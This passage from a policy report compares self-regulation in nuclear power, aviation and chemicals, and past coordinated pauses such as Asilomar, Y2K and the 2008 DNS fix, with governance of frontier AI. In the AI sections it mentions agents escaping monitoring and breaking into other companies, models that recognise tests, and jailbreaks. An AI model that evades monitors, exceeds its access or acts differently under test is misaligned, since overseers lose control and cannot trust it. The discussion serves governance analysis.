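The FAA attributes the 83% fall to CAST together with new aircraft, regulations and other work. One of the biggest improvements was an instrument that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working version had crashed that way. CAST promoted the instrument, but the FAA also made it compulsory on airliners, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of CAST's promotion from the effect of the FAA's requirement.

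The figures cover only American airlines, so they leave out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing takes part in CAST, but it designed the plane under pressure to match a new Airbus. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years of existing data, which nobody had acted on in time.

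### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry fell, and most people did not distinguish between its companies. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes contain more than 100 practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours.

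The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the association told them to "move at the pace that's right for them". By 2000, it had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

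This programme is much easier to evaluate than INPO, because most chemical companies did not join it. King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and checked whether it polluted more or less than predicted.

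Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme made pollution worse, though they were more confident that it had not helped. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had little to do with the programme.

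Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If companies join because they have trouble reducing pollution, the programme will look less effective than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. But the New Jersey rules don't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana change after Dow joins for this reason, the programme is probably the cause.

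In an early version of their analysis, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7% to 9% in some versions of the test. Their final analysis, of 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The size of the effect depends on the data and method, but neither analysis shows a benefit. Companies may have used membership as a substitute for reducing pollution.

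The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. Another method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting point. Even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

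Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents than against routine emissions because companies had more reason to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. AI companies may similarly do more to stop their agents from breaking into other companies than to limit their models' contribution to online fraud, which is harder to trace to any one developer.

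Responsible Care also seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less once the programme existed. If the programme reassured investors even though it did not reduce pollution, companies had less reason to strengthen it.

King and Lenox hoped that outside inspectors would solve the problem, and the industry made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found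 no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the right procedures, and a company can have them and still pollute. The auditors promised in the White House Accord could similarly confirm that an AI company has a system for monitoring its agents without finding out how often agents escape it.

### Would the same arrangements work for AI?

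Five conditions help to explain why these programmes had such different results:

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Strong after Bhopal | Moderate |
| Number of firms | 22 members | Dozens of airlines, plus manufacturers | About 160 members among some 1,500 firms | About five leading developers |
| Sanctions by the industry | Ranking, dearer insurance, suspension | None | Expulsion, in theory | None so far |
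| Regulator in reserve | Can close a plant | Can ground aircraft | Enforces pollution laws but not the codes | No federal agency with power to stop a model |
| Measuring safety | Fairly easy | Easy for accidents, harder for new risks | Easy for emissions, harder for rare disasters | Very hard |

**Shared reputation.** After Three Mile Island, the NRC went more than 30 years without approving construction of a new reactor. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could similarly damage every AI developer. This shared risk would give developers a reason to watch one another, but a weaker one than nuclear utilities had. Most households in 1979 could not change their electricity supplier, so a utility won no customers from another's accident. Someone who stops trusting ChatGPT can switch to Claude in minutes, so an accident at one AI company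 could help its rivals unless it were bad enough to turn people or governments against AI in general.

AI has an advantage in its small number of firms. The heads of five companies can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stopped cooperating. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, some people proposed copying INPO for offshore oil drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* explained that one objection was that the oil industry had many more companies and more varied technology. But a small group can grow quickly. Even INPO had had little contact with some of the new companies designing small reactors, according to American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO has years to find the owner of a new reactor, because the reactor needs a licence before it can operate, but a start-up or a Chinese developer can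 publish an open-weight model without asking anyone.

Responsible Care suggests that a code with no penalties achieves little where safety costs money. AI companies could copy INPO's ranking fairly cheaply by having an evaluator with access to every company present the results to their chief executives. But they have no equivalent of the law that makes expulsion from FINRA a serious penalty.

Insurance could penalize carelessness financially, without relying on embarrassment. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that the law require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. Suppose five developers share losses equally and one causes $10 billion of damage. Each of the other four pays $2 billion, so they have a strong reason to inspect the careless one beforehand. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear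 without government intervention. It also couldn't cover the worst disasters, which would bankrupt all its members.

Penalties between competitors also raise legal problems. Antitrust and trade secrets were a greater concern for the oil industry than they had been for regulated utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. AI companies compete even more directly, so they would probably need an independent body to rank them and set the penalties.

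A government regulator backs self-policing in nuclear power and aviation. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because INPO rarely needed it but members knew it was there. The FAA sits on CAST itself and can turn a voluntary measure into a rule. In the chemical industry, the government enforced its own pollution limits but not the stricter promises in Responsible Care. *Changing Business as Usual*, from the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, concludes that offshore companies will not reduce risk enough without effective government oversight, and that government oversight cannot do everything by itself. AI companies are setting up self-policing before government oversight is in place, so a developer that ignores the planned Standards Authority will have much less to fear than a utility that ignores INPO.

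INPO also does not lobby or promote nuclear power, because doing so could damage its credibility. In the chemical industry, the same association supervised members and lobbied against regulation. AI developers could easily avoid this mistake by forbidding the Standards Authority to lobby for them.

Safety is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns at reactors that run for decades, and airlines can count near misses per flight. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and current models often recognise when someone is testing them. Lists of AI incidents are useful, but they do not give rates. If one company reports ten break-ins by its agents and another reports five, the first may still be safer if its agents did ten times as much work. Developers could fix this by agreeing on what counts as an incident and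 reporting incidents per million hours of agent activity. They would also need to protect people who report mistakes, as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) does, or companies that reported more honestly would look more dangerous. Even a good rate would be little help in estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

Timing is another difference. INPO appeared within nine months of Three Mile Island, while the chemical industry took almost five years after Bhopal. To their credit, AI companies started planning their standards body before any comparable disaster, but they may find it harder to agree on expensive rules while the danger still seems hypothetical to many people. The Hugging Face break-in could scare them into action, as Three Mile Island scared the utilities even though it killed nobody. The utilities, however, feared losing their permission to operate, which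 no AI company yet has reason to fear.

None of the three industries limited how fast its members could improve their products. INPO did not ask utilities to postpone better reactors, and new aircraft helped CAST move towards its target. Better safety often saved utilities and airlines money, because shutdowns and crashes are expensive. By contrast, an AI developer that delays a more capable model may lose customers and its place at the frontier, even if nothing goes wrong.

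## When have rivals or researchers held back or prepared together before?

Rivals and researchers have occasionally agreed to hold something back, usually for a short time and a narrow purpose. Biologists suspended two types of genetic experiment in 1974, and competing software makers kept a fix secret in 2008 until they could all release it. Companies and governments prepared for the Year 2000 computer fault without slowing anything down. According to the US government, American carmakers also jointly delayed pollution controls in the 1950s and 1960s.

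### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread cancer. Berg couldn't rule this out and postponed the experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

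By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used the technique to give *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. Worried colleagues contacted the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg for advice. On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

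- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings in bacteria called plasmids.

Other work could continue, though the signatories urged caution with animal genes. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly how long they would have to wait. The 11 signatories were leaders in the field who were giving up their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter on AI were outside the laboratories they were asking to stop.

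The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants, including 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than good laboratory habits, while the riskiest needed airlocks, showers and filtered air. The organisers still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

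The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Some experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. This gave researchers a measurable condition for going ahead. No AI developer can yet give a comparable figure for the chance that a model escapes its controls.

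The National Library of Medicine states that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so we know only that no violation was discovered. But biologists had little reason to cheat. The wait was only seven months, they could still do plenty of other experiments, and nobody had a product to sell. Biologists also earn their reputations by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. An AI company, however, can benefit from a forbidden model secretly, by using it to build the next one.

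Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA research. The NIH could still enforce the later guidelines because it funded the vast majority of projects and could withdraw support from a laboratory that broke the rules.

The rules came under more strain once the technology could make money. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Several teams then raced to make bacteria produce insulin. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines by using a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. Genentech built its insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, which exempted it from the strictest rules, while a rival Harvard team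 had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech won the race in 1978. Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology during these commercial races.

People still disagree about whether the pause was necessary. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against legislation. The National Library of Medicine, however, says that the pause slowed research only briefly and that common rules later helped it advance. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) similarly argues that local regulations around Boston made the area's biotechnology industry possible. None of this shows that the pause prevented an accident. The pause was a precaution against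 a danger that nobody could measure at the time, and it did little to delay research. The case for a longer or broader pause would have been much weaker.

People also disagree about who should have made the decisions. Yi describes historians' criticism that the participants treated the risks as a technical matter and left out ethical questions and most of the people the technology might affect. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. AI companies that negotiate a slowdown in private can expect the same criticism, and it would be more justified because they have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

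### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, because memory had once been expensive. On 1 January 2000, such a program would read the year as 00. To calculate the age of someone born in 1935, it would subtract 35 from 0 and get −35. Similar mistakes could disrupt pensions, loans and delivery schedules, or stop machines from working.

Every organisation had a good reason to repair its own systems whatever the others did, so competition didn't discourage repairs. The shared problem was finding out how ready the others were. A bank with perfect software still couldn't operate if its telephone company failed, so it needed to know whether the telephone company was ready. But a supplier that wrongly declared itself ready might face a lawsuit. U.S. senators wrote in a bill that the ability to share such information without undue fear of litigation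 was critical.

The White House proposed a remedy in July 1998, and twelve weeks later President Clinton signed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). If a company shared information about its preparations in good faith, plaintiffs generally could not use the disclosure in court to prove that its statements were true. The law did not excuse a company whose software failed. It also created what FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Information & Readiness Disclosure Act* calls a "very narrow" antitrust exemption, which ended on 14 July 2001. Companies could exchange information and work together on repairs, but could not agree to boycott anyone, divide up a market, or fix prices or output.

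A similar law for AI could protect incident reports and shared safety tests. It would not protect an agreement to slow down, which might count as fixing output. It is encouraging that the 1998 law passed quickly, but Congress faced a deadline that nobody could dispute or postpone. President Clinton noted in his *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) that little more than a year remained.

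The US Commerce Department estimated that the preparations cost the United States about $100 billion, and common estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. When the day came, very little went wrong. The Pentagon temporarily could not process images from some spy satellites. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

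Sceptics concluded that much of the money had been wasted, because Italy, Russia and South Korea had started later, spent less and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that late starters could use repairs and updates that others had already paid for. Small failures may also have gone unreported.

Engineers could confirm that the Y2K faults were real by setting a test computer's clock forward and watching programs go wrong. It is much less clear that every repair was worth its cost. Suppose a company spends $1 million checking its most important programs and avoids a loss of $10 million, then spends another $1 million checking minor ones and avoids a loss of $50,000. Together the checks save about five times what they cost, but the company would have been $950,000 better off without the second round.

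AI companies would have an even harder time settling such an argument, because they can't test for future problems by setting a clock forward. They can test today's model, but not the one it might help build in two years. If they slow down and no disaster follows, critics will say the slowdown was unnecessary, and the companies may have no test results to show otherwise.

### The flaw in the internet's naming system

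The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered by accident that attackers could easily corrupt these translations. Someone who typed their bank's web address correctly could end up on a criminal's copy of the site.

When a server asks for an address, an attacker can try to send a false reply before the real one arrives. In 2008, many servers accepted a reply if it carried the right identification number, out of 65,536 possibilities. Kaminsky found a way to make a server ask again and again, so that an attacker could keep guessing. With 100 false replies at each attempt, the chance of success within 1,000 attempts was

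1 − (1 − 100/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 78%.

The repair left the underlying weakness in place but made it much harder to exploit, by having servers also vary the numbered channel on which they expected a reply. An attacker then had to guess among roughly four billion combinations, so the same effort would succeed only about 0.002% of the time.

The flaw was in the design of the system, so it affected nearly every company's software. On 31 March, 16 researchers met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle to plan a response. Kaminsky told MIT Technology Review, in *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, that some people were on their way there before they knew what the flaw was. Microsoft, Cisco, Sun Microsystems and other companies prepared repairs in secret and released them together on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting.

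No company had much to gain by going first. Attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, so if Microsoft had released its patch early, attackers could have used it to work out how to attack Cisco's customers, as well as Microsoft customers who had not installed it yet. This made the situation much closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. The companies had a short, specific task, they would all have suffered from an attack, and none of them had to delay a profitable product.

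Kaminsky wanted to withhold the details for about another month so that organisations could install the patch. Some people admired this, while others thought Kaminsky was showing off, according to eWeek's *DNS Protocol Flaw*. The details leaked on 21 July, 13 days after the release. Schneier wrote in *The DNS Vulnerability* that a leak was inevitable because too many people knew the secret and other experts were bound to speculate. Attack code appeared two days after the leak, and there were reports of possible attacks by 28 July, according to CircleID (2008).

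By early August, most of the 500 largest American companies had protected their machines, Kaminsky said in the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008). But in one sample of servers, about a quarter were still vulnerable a month after the release. A more complete remedy, which adds digital signatures to the replies, spread much more slowly in the following years because it required continuing work from thousands of separate operators, and each gained little from signing until others were checking signatures.

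### The carmakers who cooperated on smog

By the mid-1950s, researchers had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The American carmakers' trade association set up a committee on the problem in 1953, and in 1955 the carmakers agreed to license pollution-control technology to one another free of charge. This resembled the sharing of safety methods that many people now recommend to AI companies. The federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on pollution-control devices, according to Time's 1969 article *Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

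Internal documents make the cooperation look worse. In January 1958, the association's engineering committee endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device, as quoted in *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions rules. The purpose was to stop any company from gaining a publicity advantage over the others, as Chrysler and General Motors thought Ford had recently done by talking about its research.

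Members enforced the policy mainly by complaining to one another, and it held back competition that was pushing them towards cleaner cars. In November 1962, Chrysler announced it would test an inexpensive set of engine changes on cars in California. The others objected in private, but Los Angeles County was so pleased that it decided to buy only Chryslers with the new system for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford's president complained that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers", and Ford began fitting pollution controls to some of the cars it sold to the county.

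In January 1964, the committee adopted the goal of not meeting California's exhaust standards until the 1967 models. State law would make the standards compulsory a year after California approved at least two suitable devices. That June the state approved four, all developed by companies outside the car industry. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip most of their 1966 models to meet the standards.

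Los Angeles officials had become suspicious of the carmakers' joint research. In June 1964 S. Smith Griswold, the county's air pollution chief, said it seemed to guarantee that no company "would break ranks" (The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*). The consumer advocate Ralph Nader suggested to Griswold and the Justice Department that this might be illegal. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, and on 10 January 1969 the department brought a civil case. It accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their association of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls. It alleged, for example, that they had agreed to wait an extra year before installing a device that cost customers $5 to $10.

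The companies denied this and said they had been doing joint research. Chrysler warned that the case would discourage the cooperation the government wanted. In October 1969 the companies settled without admitting anything or paying damages to the government. States and cities had objected to the settlement because they wanted a trial or an admission that would help them claim their own damages, but the judge refused to let them join the case (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, 1970). Fifteen states then asked the Supreme Court to order a faster programme of research (State of Washington, *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, 1970). In 1972 the Court declined to hear the case itself.

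No court therefore decided whether the conspiracy happened as the government alleged. The documents are good evidence that the companies wanted to coordinate their timing, but weaker evidence of how much cleaner the air would otherwise have been, since some of the early devices didn't work well.

The settlement barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential applied research, though they could still share basic research and testing methods. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms to allow lawful joint research, but kept the ban on agreed delays for another five years. The government had apparently concluded that shared research was acceptable as long as each company decided for itself when to use the results.

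AI companies could apply that distinction to their own safeguards. Suppose three developers could install a new monitoring system after two, six and twelve months. If they agree to introduce it on the same day, the two faster companies must wait for the slowest, and all three run without it for a year. If they agree to introduce it within eight months, the two faster companies can still install it as soon as they are ready, and the third has to work faster. An agreement on safety should therefore set a minimum that any member may exceed.

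### What frontier AI has in common with them

Slowing down AI development would be harder than any of the three successful efforts, mainly because a company could gain so much by continuing:

| | Known date | Task | Participants | Gain from breaking ranks | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A conference early the next year | Avoid two types of experiment | A small research field | Small at first | Other scientists, the press, later the NIH |
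| Year 2000 | 1 January 2000 | Repair dates in software | Nearly everyone who used computers | None | Customers, investors and governments |
| Naming flaw | 8 July 2008 | Release one repair | A small group of software makers | Almost none | Little before the release |
| Carmakers | Agreed model years | Hold back pollution controls | Four main companies | Publicity and sales | Local officials, then the Justice Department |
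| Slowing frontier AI | None | Still disputed | About five leading developers | Possibly a lasting lead | Growing, but incomplete |

The pause on recombinant DNA is the closest precedent, because leading researchers stopped promising work before anyone had come to harm. But that pause lasted seven months, which is longer than the usual gap between the leading American AI companies, so a developer that secretly kept working through a pause of that length could go from last place to first. Governments also don't pay for most frontier AI research, so they can't cut off its funding as the NIH could. They would need other leverage, such as access to chips, government contracts or a law.

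Berg and his colleagues showed how to make a pause easier to accept by naming only two types of experiment, leaving the rest of the field open and scheduling a meeting to decide what came next. Amodei's proposed waiting period is similarly narrow, since it would restrict only one use of a new model. But a company would still have more reason to cheat than a biologist did in 1974.

Some of the work described earlier is much more like the 2008 repair. If researchers found a jailbreak that worked on every company's models, the companies could prepare their defences quietly and announce them together. Each would know what to do and when it had finished, and none would have to postpone its next model. The leak after 13 days suggests they should have the defences ready before they tell the public that there is a problem.

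Protecting hospitals, banks and power companies against AI-assisted hacking is more like the Year 2000 work. Thousands of organisations have to repair their own systems, and each benefits even if the others don't repair theirs. But they have no fixed deadline, because nobody knows when attackers will get a sufficiently capable model. A developer could give them an approximate deadline by promising not to release such a model before a certain month, but this would help little if a rival released an equally capable model first.

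Frontier AI is uncomfortably similar to the carmakers' case, with a few large companies, private meetings, and leaders who make joint requests to the government. The important difference is supposed to be that AI companies would delay dangerous capabilities, while the carmakers delayed a remedy. Outsiders can check this only if they can see what the companies have agreed to. The Justice Department took almost five years after Griswold's speech to sue the carmakers, but outside inventors forced the industry to change its plans within about two months of California's decision. AI companies are less likely to repeat the carmakers' delay if independent developers can offer safeguards and a regulator can require the leading companies to match them.
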